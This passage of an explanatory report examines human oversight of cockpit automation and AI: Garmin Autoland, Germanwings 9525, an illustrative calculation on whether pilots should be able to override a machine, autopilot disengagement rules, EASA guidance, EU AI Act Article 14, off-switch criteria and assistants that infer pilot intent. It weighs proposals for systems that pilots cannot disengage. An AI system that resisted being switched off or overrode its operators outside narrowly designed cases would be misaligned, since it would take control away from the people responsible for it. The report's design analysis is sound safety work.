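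A collision avoidance system works better if it can steer around terrain as well as over it. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the FAA that does not represent its policy, describes a system for light aircraft that chooses between several escape paths. It uses an ordinary autopilot, which generally commands less than 2 g. In 53 test flights, it avoided the terrain in re-creations of real crashes and caused few unwanted activations, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. LeClair and colleagues want any such system to have a manual disconnect that gives the pilot immediate control, because they expect it to occasionally activate when it shouldn't.

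### Garmin Autoland

One civil system, Autoland from the American avionics maker Garmin, can already take over entirely from the pilot of certain small aircraft. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot has not touched anything for some time or if the cabin loses pressure. It then picks an airport, flies there, reports its actions to air traffic control in a synthetic voice, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

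Autoland acts without the pilot's approval, but the pilot can cancel it with a single press of the autopilot disconnect button on the controls or the autopilot key on the panel.

Loss of cabin pressure shows why the system acts without the crew's consent. A pilot short of oxygen loses judgement before losing consciousness and often feels fine. In 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 passed out after the aircraft failed to pressurise following take-off from Cyprus. A system that needed their consent would not have helped them, and the aircraft flew on by autopilot until it ran out of fuel near Athens, killing all 121 people on board.

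Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland engaged by itself, chose an airport near Denver and landed the plane there safely.

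Neither pilot was incapacitated. They could have cancelled Autoland but left it on because, according to their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They watched the system and stood ready to take over. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* also reports that the crew chose to leave it in control.

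The machine acted first, and two pilots with full authority judged that it was doing well enough, so it did not really overrule anyone. This is good evidence that pilots who can override a machine do not necessarily interfere with it. But it is only one flight, and the explanation comes from the company that employs the pilots.

During the flight, Autoland also announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, although a pilot had spoken on the emergency frequency through an oxygen mask. The tower controller treated the aircraft as one without a working radio. AIN quotes the company's complaint that the emergency systems are "binary (all-or-nothing)" and lists this among the crew's reasons for leaving Autoland engaged. The crew apparently could not keep only the Autoland functions they wanted and do the rest themselves.

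### When the pilot is the danger

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit during the cruise. Over the French Alps, the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He ignored the controllers' calls and the captain's attempts to break in. The aircraft descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that Lubitz had crashed the aircraft deliberately. A captain of LAM Mozambique Airlines had done much the same in November 2013, killing 33 people.

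The automation on flight 9525 worked correctly and carried out a command that no sane pilot would have given. Envelope protection did not intervene because a steady descent is well within its limits.

Several people have proposed machines that could refuse a pilot's commands. The least drastic proposal is an autopilot that rejects any target altitude below the terrain. This would be cheap and would also catch honest mistakes, but a pilot determined to crash could disconnect the autopilot and push the stick forward. A ground-avoidance system like the F-16's would prevent that too, until he switched it off. To stop Lubitz, the machine would have needed to keep control against his will and then land the aircraft. In 2006, Boeing patented an autopilot of roughly this kind, intended for hijackings, which nobody on board could disengage once it was active. A few weeks after the Germanwings crash,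 the head of Germany's air traffic control organisation suggested that people on the ground should be able to take over an aircraft and land it.

A crew could not cancel such a system if it activated by mistake. On the Lufthansa flight out of Bilbao, the pilots regained normal control by cutting off the data from a frozen sensor. A machine built to defeat a hostile pilot would have to block that step, because it could not distinguish a crew fixing a fault from one disabling a safeguard. It would also need to guard the fuel switches, the circuit breakers and everything else a pilot could use to bring down the aircraft.

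Ground control also creates a security problem. A radio link that can take control of an aircraft away from its pilots would attract attackers, and one successful attack could affect many aircraft, while a murderous pilot can crash only one. The link also has to work over oceans and when other things have gone wrong on board.

Someone must then be able to unlock the machine. If the captain has a code, a hijacker can force the captain to reveal it, and a suicidal captain can use it. If only ground staff have the code, a crew whose radio has failed can't unlock a machine that has activated by mistake. Cockpit doors raised the same problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced doors that someone inside could keep locked even if a person outside entered the emergency code. The lock that kept attackers out also kept the captain out on flight 9525.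 The safety of a lock therefore depends on who is chosen to control it.

Keeping two people in the cockpit at all times was a simpler remedy. EASA recommended it to airlines within days of the crash, then relaxed the recommendation in 2016 to let them decide based on their own risk assessments. A cabin attendant standing in for the absent pilot might not overpower the other pilot, but could at least open the door. Reduced-crew operations would remove that safeguard on flights with only one person awake at the front, making the argument for a machine that can refuse a pilot's commands harder to dismiss.

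### Weighing rescues against false activations

A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. **All the numbers are invented.** Suppose real hazards occur at a rate *a* per flight hour, and the pilot fails to deal with a share *p* of them. The machine catches a share *c* of those failures, but the pilot wrongly overrides it in a share *w* of the cases it catches. The machine also activates falsely at a rate *f* per flight hour, and each false activation has a chance *d* of killing people.

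Intervention then prevents *a·p·c·(1−w)* fatal accidents per flight hour and causes *f·d*. The override raises *w* because it lets pilots spoil some good rescues, and lowers *d* because it lets them stop most bad interventions.

| Per flight hour | Pilot can override | Pilot cannot override |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards, *a* | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Pilot fails, *p* | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Machine catches the failure, *c* | 0.9 | 0.9 |
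| Pilot wrongly overrides, *w* | 0.1 | 0 |
| False activations, *f* | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| A false activation is fatal, *d* | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Accidents prevented | 2.43 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Accidents caused | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Net gain | +1.43 × 10⁻⁷ | −2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

If pilots can override the machine, it prevents about one fatal accident in every seven million flight hours. If they can't, it carries out more good rescues but causes an extra accident about every four million hours.

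LeClair and colleagues propose a similar test for real systems. They divide the risk of collision with the system by the risk without it, so a result below 1 means the system reduces the risk. In the example, this ratio is about 0.5 with an override and 1.8 without one.

Pilots' bad judgement alone cannot reverse the ranking. Even if they wrongly cancelled every good rescue (*w* = 1), the version with an override would lose 1 × 10⁻⁷, which is still less than the 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ lost without it. Three other assumptions can change the result:

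- **False activations.** If *f* falls below about 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, the machine without an override does more good than harm. Below about 6.8 × 10⁻⁷, it does better than the machine with one, because there are then so few false activations that stopping them is worth less than the rescues pilots spoil.
- **How deadly a false activation is.** If pilots can seldom stop one in time, the override loses most of its value. Once *d* exceeds about 0.024, even the version with an override does net harm. This could happen close to the ground.
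- **How common the hazard is.** If *a* is more than about 15 times higher, locking the pilot out becomes the better choice. Fighters that dive at the ground for a living are nearer to this than airliners are, which helps explain why the F-16's developers restricted the pilot's control during a rescue.

The invented hazard rate is much too high for today's airliners. Airlines made about 35 million flights in 2025. If each lasted two hours, the example's rate would produce around 21 crashes a year from this one hazard if no machine intervened, whereas Airbus counted three fatal accidents from all causes. If *a* were ten times lower, the machine with an override would also do net harm if it activated falsely more than about once in 400,000 flight hours.

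Light aircraft have far more accidents for a machine to prevent than airliners do. LeClair and colleagues cite an FAA estimate of about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours for small single-engine aeroplanes in poor visibility, though not all of these are collisions with the ground. For such aircraft, the report proposes limiting false activations that create a risk of collision to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour en route and 10⁻⁴ near airports. A limit that suits a light aircraft in the mountains could be too loose for an airliner.

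The example also assumes that the machine doesn't change how pilots behave. If they relaxed because of it and *p* doubled to 0.6, the net gain with an override would shrink from 1.43 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.86 × 10⁻⁷.

A pilot like Lubitz would override every rescue, so only a machine he could not override could prevent the crash. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a pilot sets out to crash once in 100 million flight hours, and that the machine stops 90% of these attempts. If 5% of its false activations were fatal, they would have to occur less than once in about 5.6 million flight hours for the machine to do more good than harm. This limit is more than 50 times stricter than the en-route limit proposed for light aircraft, and the calculation leaves out the chance that somebody hacks the machine.

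## What must an off switch do, and what does switching off cost?

An off switch has to stop the right function and leave the crew with an aircraft they can fly. Regulators have long had rules about this for autopilots, but so far they have issued only guidance and proposals for AI. Even a well-designed switch has a drawback, because it returns the work to people who may not have done it for hours or, with hand-flying at cruising altitude, for years.

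### The rules for autopilots

The American rule for airliners, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, requires each pilot to have quick disengagement controls for the autopilot and autothrust. The autopilot's control must be on both control wheels or their equivalent, such as a sidestick, and the autothrust's on the thrust levers, so that pilots can reach them while flying. The manufacturer must also assess what would happen if the system stayed on after a pilot pressed the button.

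The rule limits the disturbance when a function disengages. In normal conditions, the disturbance may add slightly to the crew's workload or cause passengers some discomfort. In rare or abnormal conditions, it may cause non-fatal injuries, but recovering from it must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

When the autopilot disengages, both pilots must get a warning that they can see, hear and distinguish from any other. Autothrust disengagement requires only a caution, which is a less urgent alert. The displays must also show the automation's current mode and any change of mode. The position of a selector switch does not meet this requirement.

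A 1972 accident shows why changes of autopilot mode matter. The crew of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar near Miami was busy with a faulty landing-gear light when a pilot probably bumped the control column. This switched off the altitude hold but left the rest of the autopilot on. Nobody noticed the slow descent in time, and 101 people died. Accidental disengagement still happens. SKYbrary's *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect* (2025) lists an accidental press of the disconnect button among the causes, along with unintended trim inputs and faults in fly-by-wire systems. A button that a pilot can reach instantly is also easy to press by mistake, so pressing it needs to trigger a loud warning.

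Europe's counterpart is CS 25.1329, which EASA described as corresponding to the American rule when it proposed the current approach. *CRD to NPA 18/2006* (2007), EASA's replies to comments, shows that the accompanying guidance also covers where the disengagement controls go and how large a jolt is acceptable when a pilot overrides the autopilot.

### Pushing against the autopilot

A startled pilot is likely to pull or push before looking for a button. The American rule therefore prohibits the autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew pushes against it, and requires that pilots be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while autothrust is on. AINonline's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) reports that that year's amendment added requirements for override, speed protection and cockpit indications in future designs. The amendment brought the American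 rules closer to European practice and to what the NTSB had called for.

One accident behind these concerns happened at Nagoya in 1994, when the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 accidentally selected go-around mode during an approach. The pilots pushed the nose down to land, while the autopilot trimmed the stabiliser nose-up to climb. They eventually disconnected the autopilot, but this left the stabiliser where the autopilot had put it. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

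Twenty years later, lightning struck a Loganair Saab 2000 approaching Sumburgh in Shetland. The captain probably assumed the strike had disconnected the autopilot, and pulled the nose up. The autopilot was still on and trimmed the nose down to return to the selected altitude. The controls felt unusually heavy, which the captain may have taken for lightning damage. The aircraft dived to about 1,100 feet above the sea before the crew recovered.

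The *G LGNO Safety Recommendation Document*, named after the aircraft's registration, records that British investigators asked EASA in August 2016 to have such autopilots modified if necessary. EASA replied in April 2022, citing a 2018 directive on the Saab 2000 and amended guidance for autopilots generally. The 2006 American amendment had applied only to new designs, and the Saab had entered service in the 1990s, so better rules on override can take decades to reach the whole fleet.

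An autopilot that disconnects too easily is also a problem. *SE032*, a set of design goals for automatic flight systems, says that the autopilot should yield to significant manual force but should not disconnect when it is properly correcting a deviation. An accidental bump could switch the autopilot off if the force threshold is too low, while a threshold that is too high could mean a pilot spends the first seconds of an emergency struggling to override the autopilot.

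These rules also leave gaps, because the disconnect button does not turn off envelope protection. Pressing it would not have stopped the Lufthansa aircraft from pushing its nose down. An AI system that calculates altitudes and sends them to the autopilot could create a similar gap. If the AI sent a wrong altitude, pressing the button would stop the autopilot, but the AI could keep running and send the same altitude again as soon as the pilots re-engaged the autopilot.

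### What EASA expects of AI

EASA's March 2024 concept paper sets out guidance, not yet binding, for machine-learning systems. Under this guidance, the pilot should be able to intervene in every action of a system that works as a teammate. For more autonomous systems only, the guidance limits the override to cases where safety requires it.

According to the paper, a system should also tell the pilot about any decision that procedures require someone to check, early enough for the pilot to veto it. EASA's example is a system that can lower the landing gear. Because this affects the aircraft's performance, the system should inform the crew first and let them acknowledge the action or not. Similarly, one of the test pilots interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted to be involved before the aircraft did anything automatically.

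EASA points out that switching off an AI system will have some consequences the pilot knows about and others the pilot doesn't, and it wants the system to explain both. It also expects the system to detect whether it has stopped functioning, is producing inappropriate output or is relying on bad information. The last two are hard for a system to detect in itself. The fault that corrupts its advice may also corrupt its diagnosis, so an independent check would be safer.

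The November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, continues this work. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as independent of any particular technology and lists human oversight among their subjects. EASA also took comments until 12 August 2026 on its draft guidance for remote and unattended operations, where an off switch on the flight deck does not help.

### Does the EU AI Act require a stop button?

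Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

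A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still, but stopping a computer doesn't necessarily make an aircraft in flight safe, so someone has to define the safe state. A blank screen may be enough for an assistant that suggests airports. If a function that controls pitch is switched off, a person or another system has to take over that control.

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to AI on an airliner. The Act's list of product-safety laws includes the EU's basic aviation regulation only as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft, and most of the Act doesn't apply directly even to those. Instead, Article 108 amends the aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, when it makes detailed aviation rules about AI that serves as a safety component. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements.

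A pilot therefore can't use Article 14 to demand a stop button, and the wording of the aviation rules will matter more to pilots than the Act. EASA also has some freedom in how it takes the article into account. For example, it could accept a function that switches to a simpler backup if stopping the AI would be more dangerous.

### A test for the off switch

The autopilot rules, EASA's guidance and the accidents suggest six conditions that a cockpit AI should meet before anyone claims that pilots can switch it off:

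1. The pilot notices the fault. The display shows what the system is doing, and the crew can check it against a source that doesn't depend on the same software.
2. The pilot knows which function is causing it.
3. The pilot can reach one control that stops this function. If the function can move the aircraft, the pilot can reach it without letting go of the flight controls.
4. The function stops, and stays stopped until the pilot turns it back on.
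5. The reversion is flyable. A crew of ordinary skill can cope with the aircraft as the function leaves it, including its trim and speed, and with the tasks that return to them.
6. The crew learns what it has lost, including any other function that relied on the one they switched off.

Suppose an AI function plans the descent and sends altitudes to the autopilot, and one of them is too low for the mountains ahead. The pilots can notice this if the display shows the minimum safe altitude next to the target altitude. They also need to see that the target came from the AI and not from the flight plan they entered. The autopilot button would stop the automatic descent, but the AI needs a separate off switch so that the bad altitude does not return. The pilots must then level off and plan the rest of the descent themselves. If the AI had also been calculating the landing distance, they need to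 know that this figure is no longer up to date.

A failure at any step can make the switch useless. If a crew completed each step 95% of the time and the steps were independent, they would complete all six only 74% of the time. The 95% is only illustrative, and in practice the steps affect one another, since a pilot who doesn't know which function is at fault is unlikely to reach for the right control. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX met the fourth condition, but on Ethiopian 302 they failed the fifth.

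### Muting, disengaging and cutting the power

When pilots say they want to turn an AI system off, they may mean any of three things. If an assistant talks too much during an approach, they may only want it to be quiet. Muting stops the speech, but the system keeps running and may still send data to other systems. Muting therefore doesn't deal with the fault if the system's advice is wrong.

Muting can also hide information that the crew needs. EASA considers a mute function "neither sufficient nor acceptable" when spoken communication with an AI system is breaking down. The system should switch to another channel, such as a screen, confirm that this channel works and let the pilot turn speech back on later. This is sensible for warnings, but a busy pilot will not want every suggestion to reappear as text. A designer could let pilots silence suggestions completely while keeping the few alerts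 that affect safety.

Disengaging a function ideally leaves everything else running. Pulling a circuit breaker cuts power to a whole computer, including functions that were working properly, and designers may never have intended crews to do this in flight.

On AirAsia flight 8501, the A320 lost in December 2014, a minor fault in the system that limits rudder movement had triggered the same alert several times. The crew could have continued safely with this fault, but Indonesian investigators concluded that someone had probably pulled the circuit breakers of the two computers involved to reset them. This disconnected the autopilot and autothrust and removed the stall protection. The aircraft rolled sharply to the left, the co-pilot pulled the nose up, and it stalled. All 162 people on board died.

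Removing power should therefore be a last resort, for a function that won't disengage any other way. Pilots need to know in advance what else removing power will turn off. If a cockpit AI shares a computer with other functions, pilots need a way to disengage it separately in software. Otherwise, the crew may have to choose between leaving a faulty assistant on and losing a function they need.

### The ironies of automation

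Writing mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people struggle to take over from machines. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must then monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

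People are bad at both monitoring and taking over, for reasons that automation makes worse. Even a motivated person can't keep watching closely for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens. Skills also fade without use, yet an operator who takes over usually needs more skill than normal because something has already gone wrong. An operator who takes over suddenly must also work out what the process has been doing and what it is likely to do next, which someone already controlling it would know. Bainbridge noted that operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but a pilot may have only seconds.

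She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most investment in training. Airlines have an incentive to invest less, since it is hard to justify paying for practice that pilots seldom seem to need.

### How well do pilots take over?

Simulator studies support much of this, though they are small and involve conventional automation. Landman and colleagues (2017) found that 20 airline pilots followed the stall recovery procedure less well when a stall surprised them than when they expected it. Casner and colleagues (2013) gave 18 airline pilots well-practised emergencies, including a stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots handled these well when they came as they did in training, but their responses were slower and more varied when the emergencies were unexpected. A pilot who passes a scheduled check on switching off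 an AI system may therefore do worse on a real flight.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested whether flying skills fade by asking 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator, without the display aids that normally guide them. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings each month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. The two groups flew different aircraft, which may account for part of the gap. Still, the result fits the idea that experience does not protect a skill that pilots no longer use.

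Another study suggests that pilots may lose thinking skills more readily than handling skills. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

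Many proposed AI assistants take over this kind of thinking, so pilots could still fly well by hand but lose practice at comparing airports or diagnosing a fault.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) also provide evidence on the first step of the off-switch test. They tracked the eyes of 20 pilots during a simulated Boeing 747 flight. The pilots looked often at basic information such as speed and altitude but much less at the automation's mode indications, and they often missed unexpected mode changes. So a crew can fail to notice the mode even when the display meets the rule on showing it.

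These studies show that the presence of an off switch is a poor guide to how well a crew will manage after using it. None of them shows that less automation would be safer overall. Accidents have become much rarer as automation has spread, and a pilot who hand-flew every cruise would be tired by landing.

### Air France 447

The automation on Air France flight 447 correctly switched itself off because ice had made its airspeed readings unreliable, but this left two surprised co-pilots with a task they had not trained for.

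The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, and the captain was resting. The aircraft had lost its stall protection and now responded more sharply to sideways movements of the stick, and the thin air made it easy to overcontrol.

The correct response was to hold a suitable pitch and thrust and wait. The airspeed readings became valid again in about a minute. By then, the pilot flying had pulled the aircraft into a climb towards 38,000 feet, where it lost speed and stalled. The crew never went through the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection but did not work out what was happening in time either.

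French investigators found that neither co-pilot had practised hand-flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The flight computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed but did not report this directly to the crew. Instead, the pilots saw a series of messages about the systems they had lost and had to infer the cause.

The disconnection passed several parts of the off-switch test. The functions stopped and stayed off, and the crew knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but they got little help in understanding why. The aircraft was flyable at first, and crews on more than a dozen earlier flights with similar faults had kept control, which suggests the reversion was not impossible to handle. But even if most crews manage a reversion, one crew's failure can kill everyone on board, so a manufacturer also has to plan for less well-prepared crews.

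The case shows why it is not enough for an AI system to shut down whenever its confidence is low. A learned model's confidence is most likely to be low in unusual conditions, when it is also hardest for a crew to take over without warning.

### When pilots can't afford to switch it off

How much a crew loses by switching off an AI depends on what the AI does. An assistant that compares diversion airports is easy to do without, because crews can compare them as they did before it existed, with charts, weather reports and help from the airline. This takes longer and they may miss a better option, but switching the assistant off doesn't affect how the aircraft flies.

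Even then, the crew can come to depend on the assistant. EASA expects some users to forget to look for relevant information because they believe the AI "has it covered". After several years with the assistant, a crew might take much longer to find an airport without it than crews do now.

A function that the aircraft needs to stay stable is at the other extreme. On an A320, nobody would install a single button that shut down all the fly-by-wire computers, because the crew could then control the aircraft only crudely, through the stabiliser and rudder. Pilots can't reasonably demand an off switch for a function like this unless something else can take its place. EASA will avoid this problem at first by not accepting machine learning in software and hardware that need the two highest levels of assurance, which apply where a failure would be most serious.

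Flying with one pilot would create a less obvious case, in which the off switch works but the pilot has a strong reason not to use it, because the work without the AI exceeds what one person can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a busy approach, flying the aircraft takes 60% of one person's attention, and the radio, checklists and monitoring take another 50%. Two pilots can share this work comfortably. A lone pilot can manage if an AI co-pilot does the second part, but would need 110% after switching it off.

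In reduced-crew operations, a pilot may keep using an AI that seems unreliable because unreliable help may be better than none. The legal authority and physical ability to switch it off would then be of little use. Anyone who proposes such operations should therefore test whether a single tired pilot can land safely if the AI fails during the busiest part of the flight. If not, the AI is a part of the aircraft that must not fail, however its maker classifies it, and it needs a backup.

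### Making it cheaper to switch off

Partial disengagement lets pilots switch off a faulty function and keep the rest. A lone pilot could stop an AI co-pilot from choosing headings but still let it work the radio and read checklists. The King Air crew who left Autoland on apparently had no such choice. But every extra switch makes it harder to work out which one to use. A reasonable compromise would be a few switches for groups of functions that match tasks pilots already recognise, such as navigation and communication, plus one control that stops everything able to move the aircraft.

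Regular practice keeps crews able to fly by hand when the automation switches off. In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Such practice works best in good weather and light traffic. In the upper airspace where airliners cruise only 1,000 feet apart vertically, crews normally have to let an autopilot hold the altitude, so pilots must use a simulator to practise what flight 447's crew had to do, which was to fly by hand at cruising altitude.

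What pilots practise matters too. Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two groups of ten pilots to handle faults, one in a varied and unpredictable way and the other in a predictable way. The first group coped better with a surprise fault afterwards. This suggests that simulator training should include unannounced failures of the AI assistant, including ones where it keeps talking but gives bad advice. Crews should also sometimes plan a diversion without the assistant, because Casner's pilots had so much trouble with thinking tasks.

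A simple fallback controller can give the crew time to take over from the AI. It would run alongside the AI as conventional software that engineers can check line by line, while a separate monitor checked whether the AI was still working in conditions it was designed for. If it wasn't, or if the pilot pressed the switch, the fallback would take over and perform a simple task, such as keeping the wings level and holding pitch and thrust. A clear message would tell the crew, who could take over when ready. In its paper, EASA similarly expects the wider system to take over from a model that receives data outside its intended range.

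On flight 447, a controller of this kind could have held the pitch and thrust without using airspeed, because the aircraft measured its pitch with separate sensors. This might have given the co-pilots the minute they needed. But holding pitch and thrust is dangerous if the aircraft is already stalling or heading for a mountain, so the monitor also has to recognise when the fallback is unsuitable. The fallback also needs its own off switch, and pilots have to practise flying after switching it off.

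## How can a cockpit assistant follow the pilot's intentions?

Pilots complain about clumsy automation that leaves them in charge but interferes with their plans. For example, if a crew turns south to fly around a line of storms, an assistant that wrongly treats the turn as a brief deviation will keep suggesting routes back to the north.

An assistant can also steer the crew even when it misreads nothing. People who see an answer before thinking about the problem tend to only check that answer. Turning the assistant off would prevent both the misreading and the steering, but the crew would also lose its help.

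Designers first tried to infer pilots' intentions from their actions, then looked for easy ways for pilots to state them. Some newer designs supply information and leave the plan to the pilot.

### Inferring what the crew is doing

The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Pilot's Associate programme from 1986 to 1992, according to *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009). It was meant to help lone fighter pilots cope with too much information. In *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, Miller and Dorneich (2006) explain that its developers chose the word "associate" carefully because they wanted a capable system that could take some initiative but always served the pilot's goals, with the pilot's authorisation whenever feasible. By 1991, two competing teams had each demonstrated a full mission in a simulator.

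The US Army followed with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an $80 million project for attack helicopters with two pilots. It inferred the crew's intentions in four steps:

1. Before the flight, the developers loaded a model of the mission as a network of tasks, with the conditions that start and end each task.
2. In flight, the software compared the pilots' actions and the sensor data with patterns for known tasks. If a pilot swerved, swung the weapons round and made certain radio calls, this matched the response to an unexpected enemy, even if no sensor had detected one.
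3. The software marked that task as active and looked up what information it required.
4. It rearranged the displays. Symbols for threats replaced those for navigation, and the map zoomed in on the danger.

A wrong inference could therefore hide the route from a pilot who only wanted to fly on. To prevent this, each pilot had four small buttons that showed in words the software's estimate of the mission phase, each pilot's main task and the associate's main task. If an estimate was wrong, the pilot could press its button and enter the right task. This corrected the cause, so the pilot did not have to fix each display separately.

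In *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999), eight pilots in four crews flew simulated missions with and without the associate. They said it frequently recognised when they were responding to an enemy, but it sometimes announced this task when they meant to continue past the threat. Even so, they rated the buttons "of considerable use". Their average self-rated workload fell from 57 to 46 on a 100-point scale. They could switch off any of the display functions, but all eight left everything on.

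These results come from the pilots' own ratings, and each pilot had trained for about 25 hours. The simulator version inferred only one task, the response to an enemy, and even for that task the developers had to make it better at recognising a deliberate attack. Miller worked for Honeywell, which helped build the system. The trial shows that pilots can tolerate an assistant that sometimes misreads their intentions, provided they can see the mistake and correct it quickly, but not that software can infer everything a crew might intend.

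The army later tested the associate on more than 90 flights. Boeing then passed the results to a programme for unmanned combat aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program*.

Military missions suit this method because pilots train for them in detail and follow written plans. Airline flights are also highly standardised, but a captain may slow down to save fuel, to wait for a gate to open or to give a sick passenger a smoother ride, and the software may have no data to distinguish these aims.

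Miller and Dorneich mention a more familiar system of this kind, the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office that offered help with whatever the user seemed to be doing. In a word processor, a wrong guess is merely annoying. In their experience, military pilots often refused to use an associate in realistic conditions unless they could control it, or at least override it. Miller and Dorneich also found that users' first ideas about how they wanted to work with an associate often changed after even a short time with a real one, which is a reason to be careful with surveys of pilots who have never used such a system.

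### Agreeing in advance who does what

A pilot can also state in advance what the machine may do. The designers of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate also planned to allow this. For a report about an enemy position, for example, the crew could approve one or more of three arrangements: the co-pilot writes it alone, the software writes it and the co-pilot approves it, or the software sends it without approval. The software would then choose among the approved arrangements according to the crew's workload and preferences. The simulator trial did not include this feature because the developers ran out of time and money.

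British researchers made such agreements the centre of a scheme called PACT, for Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks, which they developed around 2000 for fast jets. The pilot gives each task one of six levels:

- **Under command:** the pilot does the task without help.
- **At call:** the computer advises only if the pilot asks.
- **Advisory:** the computer offers advice unasked.
- **In support:** the computer advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it.
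- **Direct support:** the computer acts unless the pilot stops it.
- **Automatic:** the computer acts alone, and the pilot can only interrupt.

An airline captain using such a scheme might set radio frequency changes to "direct support", diversion planning to "advisory" and any altitude change to "in support". Setting a level for each task is more precise than a single rule for the whole assistant, and the captain knows beforehand what the assistant may do. The crew also makes most of these decisions on the ground, when it has time.

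But a level of authority that suits a quiet cruise may be wrong in an emergency. The pilot must then change the settings while handling the emergency, or let the software change them and accept that authority may shift without a new decision by the pilot. PACT also settles only who may act, so a computer with full authority to plan a diversion can still plan the wrong one.

### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman proposed in 2007 that people delegate to automation much as a coach calls plays in American football. A play is a named plan that the coach and players already know. When the coach calls one, the players know what the coach wants and work out the details.

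On an airliner, one play might be "divert for a medical emergency". It would include finding an airport, planning the route, calculating the landing distance and asking for an ambulance. A captain in a hurry could just call the play. With more time, the captain could add a condition, such as staying within Europe, or choose the airport and delegate the rest. The assistant would show the plan before carrying it out. It wouldn't have to guess the captain's goal, because the captain would have named it.

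Parasuraman and colleagues (2005) tested the idea with a simulated game of capture the flag, in which one person directed up to eight robots. People generally did better when they could combine plays with direct commands than when they had only one of the two. The participants weren't pilots, though, and losing a robot in a game has no real consequences. Plays also take time to learn, and an emergency that nobody foresaw may not fit any of them.

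*Flight Test Results for a New Mission-Adaptive Autonomy System* (2016) describes a related form of control, flown on a US Army Black Hawk helicopter. The pilot could choose which autonomous functions to use, share control with them and redirect them at any time. Displays showed the pilot what the system planned to do. An assistant that follows the pilot's intentions also needs to show its own plans, because pilots can correct a plan before it starts only if they can see it.

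### Recommending an airport or helping the pilot find one

An assistant may not need to know the pilot's intention if it helps with an earlier part of the decision. In *Beyond Recommendations*, 32 professional pilots, nearly all of them first officers, used a tablet to choose diversion airports during simulated A320 flights. The tablet listed nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying time and the fuel left on arrival. Eight pilots used each of the tablet's four versions in three scenarios.

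The last column of the table shows how many pilots overlooked an important problem in the third scenario.

| Version | Before the emergency | During the emergency | Overlooked the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No list | Plain list, nearest airport first | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | No list | Up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | List with possible drawbacks highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
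| Both | List with possible drawbacks highlighted | Recommendations and highlights | 3 of 8 |

In that scenario, a flight from Sharm El Sheikh was about an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closed the airport. Hanover was the usual alternative, with good ground connections to Hamburg, but it was filling up with other diverted flights. The software ignored traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in the list.

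With recommendations, the pilot opens the list after the closure and sees Hanover at the top. They check the fuel, runway and weather, find nothing wrong and choose Hanover. These checks are sensible, but they only cover information the software has already used.

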